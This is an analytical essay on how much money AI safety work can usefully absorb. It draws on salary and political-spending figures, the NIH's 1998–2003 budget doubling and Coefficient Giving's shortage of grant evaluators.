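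The compute figure is the hardest to judge because researchers disagree about whether they need more. Those outside AI companies mostly told the author that compute doesn't hold them back much, while those inside said they benefit a lot from having huge amounts of it. The author suspects that outsiders haven't thought hard enough about what they could do with more. That may be partly right, but an academic who commented on *How to turn money into AI safety?* said that university safety labs lacked both large clusters and engineers, and had left projects waiting for more than a year as a result. Money for chips alone would not have fixed the shortage of engineers. Nvidia's gift to British research is worth about $50 million a year, which is half of the author's ceiling.

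### Salaries of $10 million to $100 million

The $7 billion for salaries would hire only 250 people, at an average of $28 million a year. The highest offers would match those Meta made to researchers at other AI companies. The author calls this the most optimistic case, and expects a shortage of managers to limit hiring to about 200 people at the lower rate.

The money for one $100 million salary could pay 250 people $400,000 each, but the field is short of senior researchers, and 250 junior ones can't replace someone who knows which experiments to run. A top researcher could also train others and attract them to an organisation. Hiring one away from an AI company might slow the development of more powerful systems, although the company would try to find a replacement.

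Meta offered researchers enormous sums but, in the author's view, didn't get much of the top talent. Many researchers are loyal to their employers, and the best ones already have plenty of money. A safety organisation could appeal to their conscience as Meta couldn't, but people who enjoy making AI more capable may find safety research dull or lack the right skills for it. Anthropic's listing makes high salaries even less persuasive. An employee who now owns $50 million in stock has little need for another $10 million, and may be willing to do safety work for ordinary pay.

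The 2026 plan also proposes recruiting senior researchers from AI companies, but at $500,000 to $1 million a year, which it says is what most of them earn. At $1 million each, 250 researchers would cost $250 million instead of $7 billion. The extra $6.75 billion would be worthwhile only if it brought in much better people. Otherwise, the funder would be paying more for similar researchers without increasing absorptive capacity.

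Donors can also spend more on the people they already fund. A manager at a grant fund once guessed that organisations with no obvious shortage of money could achieve 10 to 20 per cent more if they spent twice as much on their staff, for instance on personal assistants and homes near the office. By that estimate, doubling the budget of a 50-person group that costs $20 million a year would add as much output as five to ten new colleagues, at $2 million to $4 million each. That is expensive, but much cheaper than the salaries on the November 2025 list, and the group wouldn't have to recruit or train anyone.

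Very high pay also changes who applies. One reader of the bottlenecks essay thought that asking people to take a salary cut was a fairly good test of idealism, and a $10 million salary removes that test. It would also make existing staff less content with their own pay. If everyone in the 2025 count received a $200,000 rise to address this, the field would spend another $220 million a year without adding any staff.

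A more extreme proposal is to pay AI researchers to stop making AI more capable, even if they then did only slightly useful alignment work or nothing at all. Its proponent thinks this could absorb tens of billions of dollars a year. It would work only if companies couldn't replace the researchers who left, and it would encourage others to enter capabilities research in the hope of being paid to stop. The plan could therefore use up a lot of money without making AI much safer.

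Some writers want spending on this scale anyway because they expect very powerful AI soon. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field within two or three years. It supports better pay and faster growth, but argues that these would not be enough and proposes using AI labour for the rest. At $400,000 a person, $50 billion would employ 125,000 people, more than a hundred times the 2025 count. The upper figure therefore makes sense only if AI systems do most of the work.

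### Buying attention and political power

The 2026 plan starts from the claim that better research can't solve much of the problem. An AI system used for military targeting or immigration enforcement can do exactly what its operators want and still cause great harm. Even when researchers find a way to make systems safer, companies can ignore it unless the law requires them to use it. The plan therefore proposes building enough political power to pass laws. It says this work could absorb billions of dollars at once because film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already know how to spend that much.

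Companies adopt some safety techniques for commercial reasons, which is also why Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house. The claim that these techniques are optional without legislation therefore goes too far. Legislators also can't usefully require a technique that nobody has invented. But the argument does show that funding research alone would leave part of the problem untouched. Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, also found that the field neglects advocacy and communication aimed at getting its recommendations adopted.

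About 73 per cent of Americans say they favour safety requirements for AI, but few of them vote on the issue. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, AI scored 24 per cent, near the bottom of 30 issues, while the cost of living scored 84 per cent. The plan would therefore pay for films, national advertising and polling to find out which messages move people to act. It would also bring together groups that already have complaints about AI, such as parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs. The author rejects the charge that this would fake grassroots support, arguing that the complaints are real and the donors would be named.

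The plan would also fund lobbying groups, safety-minded candidates and super PACs, which are US political committees that can spend without limit on elections so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It doesn't give a budget, but lists what others have spent.

| Example | Cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Producing and marketing a blockbuster film | 200–300 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 10 |
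| Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign | 1,100 |
| AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025 | 105 |
| A super PAC linked to OpenAI | 125 |
| Meta's spending to elect friendly state officials | 65 |

These figures don't support the claim that billions could usefully be spent on politics. A donor could match the AI industry's lobbying and the two election efforts for a total of $295 million. Only a national presidential campaign costs more than a billion, and it promotes a candidate rather than a policy.

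The plan's main example of successful lobbying suggests an even smaller sum. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, about seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then weakened export controls, and a bill that Nvidia opposed failed in Congress. If the lobbying caused both outcomes, effective lobbying costs too little to absorb billions. But Nvidia's importance to the economy may have mattered more than its lobbying budget, in which case a safety group couldn't get the same result however much it spent.

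The comparison is, however, a strong argument for spending the first few million dollars. The Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000 in 2025, while the industry spent about 340 times as much on federal lobbying. Other safety groups lobby too, so the real gap is smaller. But their total spending is still so low that a few million dollars more could pay for meetings and draft laws that wouldn't otherwise exist.

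Film is a riskier purchase. *The AI Doc*, a documentary by an Oscar-winning director, opened in 786 American cinemas and sold about 64,000 tickets for a total of $713,480. *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about technology companies, reached 100 million households because Netflix promoted it to every subscriber. The author sensibly concludes that distribution matters more than reviews, and wants future films made for streaming. But a large audience is only the first step, and the author doesn't identify any law that *The Social Dilemma* helped to pass. Ronald Reagan said that the 1983 television film *The Day After* had affected his thinking on nuclear weapons, but a donor can't plan on a film reaching a president, and nobody knows how many films would fail for each one that succeeded.

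The November 2025 list allows up to $500 million a year for public awareness, a figure that is no better supported. The list's author could find no American awareness campaign that cost much more than $80 million a year, the cost of an anti-smoking campaign. Coca-Cola spends about $4 billion a year on advertising, but the author thinks spending that much to promote AI safety would backfire. The $500 million ceiling is a guess between these two figures, and is more than six times the cost of the only comparable public campaign.

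### What political money may not achieve

The law would keep much of the new AI wealth out of elections. The 2026 plan is advice to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a 501(c)(3) and can't fund a super PAC. The charities and donor-advised funds that will receive Anthropic employees' pledged shares can't either, and Anthropic has ruled out political gifts of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund. Together, these three sources account for about $274 billion of the $392 billion in AI holdings that donors have set aside or pledged. The foundation and the charities could still pay for films, polling and public education, so they could fund the plan's media work.

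Even when donors can legally spend money on elections, doing so may only provoke the other side to spend more. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the Public First network supported Alex Bores, while Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, tried to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending behind Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. According to Leicht, opponents can often derail a large political effort for a fraction of its cost.

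We can't tell from one race how Bores would have done without the money. The spending may also have helped beyond this race, because an easy victory for Leading the Future would have made other candidates afraid of it. But the race does show that being able to spend a large sum on politics is different from being able to use it well. At $19 million a district, a donor could spend $8.3 billion on all 435 House seats without getting a law passed.

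Leicht expects political money to do most of its good early on, by helping politicians find a safety message that suits their voters. After that, more money goes mainly towards winning elections, which is much harder. The first few million dollars spent on a candidate or party would therefore be far more valuable than the next hundred million. Dickens's finding of neglect would also suggest this.

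A broad coalition can also work against the laws its funders want. In mid-2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed a bill with a federal version of the strictest state rules for the most powerful AI systems. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Several safety groups opposed it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan linking the loss of state laws to school shootings. Leicht, who liked the bill, argues that an alliance including child-safety campaigners, unions and populists is good at stopping legislation but can't easily accept a compromise on AI safety. The coalition in the 2026 plan would be at least as broad.

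Safety groups reasonably answered that a better bill might become possible as public concern grows. The disagreement is about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. If it is several years away, waiting for a stronger law may be better, but if it is close, a flawed law now could be more useful.

Political organisations probably can't absorb billions immediately either. Advertising agencies can start work within a week, but people in Washington distrust new groups with a lot of money and no record. Leicht thinks a new organisation needs experienced staff with good reputations, time to test its messages and some history of spending before it can use large sums well. He recommends many separate groups with different politics, so that opponents can't easily attack them all as one movement. Donors could commit money in advance so that founders can start building before the shares are sold. The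 drawback is that experienced political staff won't let a safety funder choose their tactics.

Nobody yet knows which message or law to support. People who prefer one coordinated campaign reply that scattered groups may waste money and contradict one another. That objection would be strong if the right choices were known, but until then, several competing efforts would at least provide some evidence of what works. A reader of the 2026 plan suggested getting that evidence for even less money by giving its author $1 million for six months of trials and focus groups, then asking for a plan to spend $100 million.

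### Ceilings based on what others have paid

Replacing the most optimistic guesses with prices someone has paid gives more cautious ceilings. The political figure below is the industry's $105 million in federal lobbying plus half of the $190 million in election money, which is assumed to cover a two-year cycle.

| Use | Yearly ceiling ($ millions) | Support for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 250 senior researchers at $1 million each | 250 | Usual pay at AI companies, but a guessed number of people |
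| Lobbying and elections | 200 | The AI industry's own spending |
| Compute for experiments | 100 | Still a guess |
| Public awareness | 80 | An American anti-smoking campaign |
| Total | 630 | |

This total is close to the $600 million in the November 2025 list, excluding salaries, but the money is divided very differently. Spending on awareness falls from $500 million to $80 million, and most of the difference goes to researchers on ordinary senior pay. Precedents are also weak evidence of value, because the AI industry may have wasted much of its $295 million.

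The total could easily be too high for the first year, because 250 senior researchers would need managers, engineers and somewhere to work, and a new lobbying group would need time to earn trust. A donor with $1 billion a year would still have at least $370 million left if every item reached its ceiling. A one-off purchase of masks could use about $3 billion, but spending the rest on research every year would require organisations and trained people that don't yet exist.

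## The doubling of US medical research funding, 1998–2003

US medical research is the best-studied case of a field whose funding grew faster than its supply of trained people and laboratories. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of basic research in biology, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. A coalition in Congress had asked for the budget to double over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The budget then rose by only 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, fell by 0.1 per cent in 2006 and stayed level in 2007, while prices kept rising.

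The economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the episode in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* because President Bush wanted a similar increase for physics and engineering. They concluded that the surge and the sudden stop did avoidable damage, mostly to young researchers. Their evidence for a shortage after 2003 is strong, but they have much less evidence that slower growth would have produced more science.

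### What happened to grants and researchers

The NIH's most important grant is the R01, which pays for a scientist to run their own laboratory. Many academic biologists' research careers depend on winning one.

| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists new to NIH funding | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
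| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

An applicant's chances of getting a grant hardly changed while the NIH's budget doubled, because the number of applications grew about as fast as the number of grants. In 2006 the NIH made 19 per cent fewer of these grants than in 2003, and fewer than in 1998, although its budget was about 5 per cent larger than in 2003 before adjusting for inflation.

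Inflation explains only part of this. Adjusted for the rising price of biomedical research, the budget grew by 66 per cent during the doubling and fell by 10.9 per cent between 2004 and 2007. It was still nearly 50 per cent above its 1998 level, so Freeman and Van Reenen exaggerate when they write that the fall undid much of the increase.

The NIH had also made its grants larger. Between 1997 and 2003 the number of awards for new projects rose by 30 per cent, but their average size rose by 59 per cent, from about $217,000 to $345,000. The NIH also had many more grants to keep funding. Its total number of research grants, which includes other types and apparently those already under way, rose from 33,703 in 1998 to 46,081 in 2003 and was 46,797 in 2006. The field as a whole didn't shrink, but people who needed a new grant or a renewal found it harder to get one.

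Those people responded by applying more often. In 2003, 51 per cent of the scientists who won money for a new project did so at the first attempt, but by 2007 only 28 per cent did, and each extra attempt could delay the work by perhaps a year. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model. If a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying, a second application is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. An outstanding scientist with a 90 per cent chance gains only 9 points from a second try, so applies only once. If the chance drops to 80 per cent, a second try adds 16 points and the same scientist applies twice. Cutting the number of grants can therefore increase the number of applications, giving reviewers more to read when they are also busier writing their own.

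Making grants larger didn't solve this problem at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of US research outside medicine. It raised its average award by 72 per cent between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time on proposals. The number of awards rose by only 13 per cent while proposals rose by 58 per cent, so the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent.

According to Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2023), academic medical centres grew during the doubling and hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning their salaries lasted only as long as the grants did. When budgets tightened, laboratories came under pressure to cut staff. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9 per cent of their principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups.

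Postdocs, who have finished a doctorate but still work in someone else's laboratory, were the most exposed. Their number in the biological sciences rose by 18 per cent during the doubling, and much of the increase came from people born abroad. Full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent, so an already bad imbalance between the two groups became only slightly worse. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but no more than 20 to 30 per cent of those in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research.

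The ageing of grant holders also began long before 1998. The average age of scientists winning a first R01 rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22 per cent of these grants in 1980 but 3 per cent in 2005. Competition had been growing for even longer. According to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, about 60 per cent of applications succeeded in the late 1940s and 1950s. The doubling didn't cause or reverse either trend, because the NIH spent the extra money through the same system.

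The money's effect on science is hard to measure. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept rising after 1999 at about the same pace as before. One study compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed, and found that a grant led to only slightly more publications. But some unsuccessful applicants probably found other money, which would hide part of the benefit. Paper counts are also a poor measure of quality, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. A funder can be fairly confident that the sudden stop hurt people, but not that the extra $13 billion a year was a poor investment.

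### Why a flat budget produces a shortage

A grant that lasts several years commits part of future budgets. While the budget grows, the funder can pay for new grants with both the annual increase and the money freed as old grants end. When growth stops, only the freed money is available.

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year, and each grant costs $1 million a year for four years. At first 100 grants are running, and each year 25 end and 25 begin. The budget then rises by $20 million a year for five years, to $200 million, and stays there.

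| Year | Budget ($ millions) | Owed on earlier grants ($ millions) | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| 4 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 7 | 200 | 155 | 45 |

In year 6 the number of new grants falls by 31 per cent, although the budget hasn't fallen. If 260 people apply in both years, the success rate drops from 25 to 17 per cent. If the cost of each grant also rises by 3 per cent in year 6, the funder can afford only 39 new ones and the rate drops to 15 per cent. More people may also apply, because those who trained during the boom are now ready to run their own projects.

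If the budget doubled over ten years, new grants would fall less when growth ended, from 55 to 45, or by 18 per cent. But the slower increase would also pay for less research, because spending over the decade would total $1.55 billion, compared with $1.8 billion under the faster doubling.

A private funder could also prevent new grants from falling when its budget stops growing by setting aside the full four-year cost of each grant at the time of award. It would then make 30 new grants in year 1, five more each year until it reached 50 in year 5, and 50 again in year 6. The drawback is a slower start, with 170 grants running in year 5 instead of 200. Congress sets the NIH's budget annually, and Sampat describes pressure to spend money within the year.

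Another reason Freeman and Van Reenen favour gradual growth is that they assume opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 100 people at once is five times as disruptive as hiring 20 a year for five years. They concede that a sudden increase would be better if most of the cost of disruption were fixed and irreversible, but they think this is unlikely. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a plainer account of the same work in Issues in Science and Technology, they write that the big problem comes when the growth ends. This suggests that a funder should worry more about the year after its fastest growth than about the fastest year itself.

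### How much extra money becomes higher pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists can't rise quickly, a funder who offers more money may just bid up the pay of those already in the field. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with wages from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. He found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, reports that the data run from 1968 to 1994 and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such rises. This supports his explanation, because a general boom in engineering should have raised their pay too.

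He finds that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, $100 million buys only as much research as $67 million to $77 million would under those estimates. Companies also lose out, because they must pay their scientists more even if they receive no government money.

Some economists find a more favourable effect. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a World Bank paper which found that government funding significantly increases total research spending. This doesn't refute Goolsbee, because higher salaries count as research spending too. ITIF also cites a better reply, a review by Cockburn and Henderson. They read more than 60 articles and found convincing evidence of high returns to public science in the life sciences, and no systematic study showing that it did harm. Public funding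 can therefore be well worth it even when a quarter of the money goes on higher pay.

Pay probably rose less during the NIH doubling than one would expect from Goolsbee's figures. Biomedical research prices rose only about 6 per cent more than consumer prices between 1998 and 2003, and the doubling may not have caused all of that gap. This is only a rough check, because the price index covers much besides salaries, but a smaller rise in pay would fit with the arrival of so many postdocs from abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen contrast the doubling with the surge in US research money after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, when most new scientists had to come from within the country and salaries rose greatly. By the 2000s, a US laboratory could recruit worldwide.

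Whether new money pays for more research or higher salaries therefore depends largely on how quickly new researchers can enter the field. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) criticised the US government for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities could train enough of them.

### The price of a change of topic

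A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from neighbouring subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites scientists to apply. Myers scored how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched each call for applications, about 20.2 million pairs in all, using software that gives most weight to rare terms found in both. He then compared how much a closer match and more money on offer each raised a scientist's chance of applying, after allowing for the competition the scientist could expect.

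Scientists preferred to stay close to what they already knew. To get a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation, a modest change, the NIH would have to offer four times as much expected funding. For a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An early abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. Myers's later summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30 per cent, which is more than the total funding available in a typical call for proposals.

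Winners of these grants published more than equally good applicants who lost, and their papers moved towards the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be good value, because Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue them.

### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

AI safety funding is growing much faster than the NIH's budget did. The NIH's rose by about 14 per cent a year during the doubling, while Manifund's rough totals for AI safety more than triple between 2025 and 2026. One funder, Coefficient, accounts for over half of the 2026 figure, so its decision alone could end the growth. Small grants are already hard to win. The grantmaking.ai round funded about 6 per cent of its applications, far below the NIH's lowest success rates, although applying presumably took much less work than writing an R01 proposal.

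AI safety can, however, recruit from a much larger neighbouring field. Changing topic is expensive for biologists partly because their knowledge is so specialised and partly because a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who moves into safety can keep using the same chips and code, and most of the same skills. The move should therefore cost less than Myers's figures suggest, but nobody has measured it. His $4 million also pays for research by scientists who choose their own topics, so a safety organisation needn't treat it as the signing bonus for an employee. His finding that a topic's closeness to a scientist's existing work matters more than money applies more readily to AI safety. A funder will probably get more from researchers whose work already borders on safety than from higher offers to those whose work doesn't.

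Goolsbee's problem applies differently to AI safety because AI companies compete for the same people. They already set the pay of good machine-learning researchers, and philanthropists are too small to change it much. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and new money could easily raise their pay without adding to their number. Goolsbee also counts it as a loss when public money makes private research more expensive, whereas a safety funder may welcome a slight increase in the cost of developing more powerful AI. It should welcome this less if the recruits come from the companies' own safety teams.

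If the growth in AI safety funding ends suddenly, most of the people trained with that money will be able to find other work, so they would suffer less than biology postdocs did when the doubling ended. But the result could be worse for the funder than it was in biology, because some of the best-paid jobs will be in making AI more capable.

The strongest reason to accept a boom anyway is that there may be little time. Freeman and Van Reenen mostly ignore the advantage of getting results early, which is reasonable for medicine. In the worked example, the fast path funds $800 million of research in the first five years, compared with $650 million on the ten-year path. If the decisive years for AI fall within those five, the extra 23 per cent could matter far more than a shortage in year 6. But if they come later, the funder will have trained researchers and then left many of them without support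 when they are most useful.

A funder can start without knowing which is true. It can grow quickly, pay for each grant in full and keep some money back for the end of the boom. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small charge to every grant so that universities can support researchers when budgets level off. In the example, if the funder doesn't renew half of the 45 grants that end in year 6, one more year of support for those groups would cost about $23 million. A 3 per cent charge on the $800 million spent during the growth years would cover it.

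## Coefficient Giving: grants to existing groups and the shortage of grant evaluators

Coefficient Giving has grown faster than any other AI safety funder of its size. Called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient finds and evaluates grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors.

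Coefficient Giving's staff say they could give more to AI safety if they had more people to judge grants. Its growth since 2024 partly supports this, but nearly all the evidence comes from Coefficient itself.

### From proposal to payment

Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees. An investigator talks to a person or group and, if the idea looks promising, writes a short note for a senior colleague. If the colleague agrees, the investigator studies the plan, its obstacles and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. According to Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator then makes the case to senior leaders, who often decide within a week or two.

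Coefficient then recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out legal checks. More than 99.5 per cent of grants that leaders approve go through. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities abroad.

A US nonprofit whose grant takes two months to investigate and ten days to decide would therefore wait about three months, two-thirds of it for the investigation. An application can also sit in a queue before anyone starts on it.

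Coefficient has long let its staff make some decisions alone. Its older rules, described in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, let a programme officer make up to 10 per cent of their grants without expecting that senior staff would agree if they knew more. Coefficient loosened its rules further in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first talking to him.

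Conflicts of interest can slow a grant down, because an investigator in such a small field may well know the applicant. Depending on the severity of the conflict, Coefficient Giving may ask the investigator to disclose it, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the grant. Removing the investigator may leave nobody on staff who understands the subject.

After Coefficient Giving pays a grant, the investigator commonly asks for an update about every six months. Renewal requires another investigation, which concentrates on what the group has done since the last one. If Coefficient Giving decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same rate, though it doesn't promise to. The extra year would soften the kind of sudden stop that hurt young biologists after 2003, but a funder that stopped renewing a fifth of a $1 billion yearly programme would need $200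 million for these exit grants.

### Growth from 2024 to 2026

Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical safety team, wrote in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team gave $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025. The chief executive's letter, published after the year ended, gives slightly higher figures. Coefficient has since published totals for a broader group of programmes.

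| Coefficient's grants ($ millions) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety team | 46 | 157 | no figure |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by about September |

Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand technical safety grants in 2024. Early the next year it invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to award roughly $40 million over five months (*Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, 2025). Applicants only had to write 300 words at first. The team also changed how it approved these grants to move faster, and had made more than 200 by the end of the year.

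The 2026 increase is even larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the broader group of programmes committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Even the leaders of the largest funder couldn't predict six months ahead how much it would be able to spend. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would be busy creating new organisations.

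Bigger grants explain part of the increase. Of all the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made, most came in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI add up to about $300 million. An evaluator doesn't need a hundred times as long to judge a $100 million grant as a $1 million one, so a funder can spend much more without hiring many more people, although each mistake then costs much more.

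### Whether evaluators were the limit

Mendel reports that his team's staff and its grants both roughly tripled within a year, while the "distribution of impact per dollar" of its grants stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the new staff should have ended up funding worse ones. On the logarithmic curve from the first section, going from $40 million to $140 million cuts the marginal return by 71 per cent, but the team saw no such drop.

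One explanation is that new evaluators began funding new subjects instead of lower-ranked grants on the same list. Another Coefficient grantmaker said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. Suppose an evaluator spends $40 million on one subject, and two colleagues then start funding two equally important subjects that nobody else funds. If $140 million is divided equally among the three subjects, each gets about $47 million, and the marginal return is only 14 per cent lower than before.

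Evaluators can also improve the proposals they receive. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software works as intended. They say they would probably not have aimed so high otherwise. Sorting applications, however carefully, would not have produced the project. Investors have valued Theorem highly, though that doesn't show that it makes AI safer.

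All this makes a shortage of evaluators likely but doesn't prove it. The team that chose the grants also judged their value, and Mendel reported the result in a post meant to attract job applicants. He didn't publish the scores or explain how the team reached them. Many of the 2025 grants had barely begun, so the team was largely comparing two sets of expectations.

Staffing wasn't the only thing that changed in 2025. Coefficient's leaders thought that better AI systems had made safety experiments more useful, and the open call brought in proposals that the team might never have seen without it. The team may have needed more staff to handle these proposals, but the extra staff didn't generate all of them. The sample is also tiny, since the team still had only three grant investigators at the end of the year.

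Staff who lack expertise in a subject may also fail to notice what they are missing. One critic who had spoken to Coefficient three times thought most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to fund work on them. Such a team could honestly report steady value per dollar while overlooking better work. The critic still wanted Coefficient to hire, and guessed that one grantmaker with the right knowledge might double the amount of very well-directed money.

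A funder could test the claim more fairly by asking outside researchers to score a mixed sample of 2024 and 2025 grants after three years, without telling them when Coefficient made each grant. If they spent ten hours on each of 100 grants, at $200 an hour, the test would cost $200,000, about a tenth of a per cent of what the technical team gave in 2025. Including some rejected proposals would also show whether the team was turning away good work.

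In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient advertised for staff and warned that, with fewer hires, millions of dollars would sit unspent for another year. The most useful objection came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He named five groups that he thought could use an extra $10 million, including METR and the research-training programme MATS. He asked why, if evaluators are so scarce, Coefficient doesn't give the unspent money to groups it already knows.

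The reply gave several possible reasons. A group may want money from other donors. It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's funding bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack time to check whether its needs have changed, or the group may still be waiting its turn. Only the last two reasons point to a shortage of evaluators. If a further grant wouldn't clear the bar, the good opportunities at that group have run out, at least for now.

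Coefficient therefore has a stronger case for needing evaluators to create projects than to process renewals. It wants to identify gaps, such as the lack of a respected scorecard for AI companies, and recruit founders to fill them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed an open call to make time for it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* concedes in a footnote that founders are scarce too, but argues that grantmakers can find more by searching longer.

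### Dollars per evaluator

In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Manifund's table of funders lists about 110 staff working on AI safety, a higher figure probably because it includes people who don't judge grants.

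The technical team's figures give a rough idea of how much one evaluator can handle. Its $157 million in grants works out to about $52 million for each of its three investigators. If they handled all 200 grants themselves, each made about 67 in the year. At two months per investigation, each would have had about 11 under way at a time.

| Yearly spending on AI safety | Per evaluator, if there are 60 | Per evaluator, if there are 30 | Evaluators needed at $50 million each |
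|---|---|---|---|
| $566 million (2025) | $9 million | $19 million | 11 |
| $1.85 billion (expected in 2026) | $31 million | $62 million | 37 |
| $4.45 billion (2026 plus the middle estimate of new AI wealth) | $74 million | $148 million | 89 |
| $18.5 billion (ten times 2026) | $308 million | $617 million | 370 |

If each of today's evaluators gave away $50 million, together they could just about distribute the money expected in 2026, but they would have little time left to look for founders, check old grants or learn new subjects. To spend ten times as much, the field would need several hundred evaluators or much larger grants.

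Hiring several hundred grant evaluators would be hard. Mendel was the last candidate left when Coefficient offered him his job, and Coefficient has often filled fewer posts than it planned. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. It looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. Some could also earn millions of dollars a year on a safety team at an AI company.

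New evaluators also need supervision. In *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, one contributor points out that a manager can review a researcher's work before it is published, but finds it harder to check a grantmaker's judgement quickly. The contributor also thinks Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. Coefficient has hired people straight from university who became successful grantmakers, but it can take only so many without more experienced managers.

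Even so, hiring an evaluator is excellent value for a large funder. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $400,000 a year, the evaluator costs 1.3 per cent of that. The hire pays for itself if it makes the $30 million do even 2 per cent more good, so it is worthwhile even if Coefficient has greatly exaggerated the benefit. Regranting can also bring in more judges, but Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's saves much.

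### What an established group can do with more money

A funder short of evaluators has good reason to expand grants to groups it already knows, because a renewal can be much quicker. Berger's letter says that creating a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first, although it may create more room for useful spending later.

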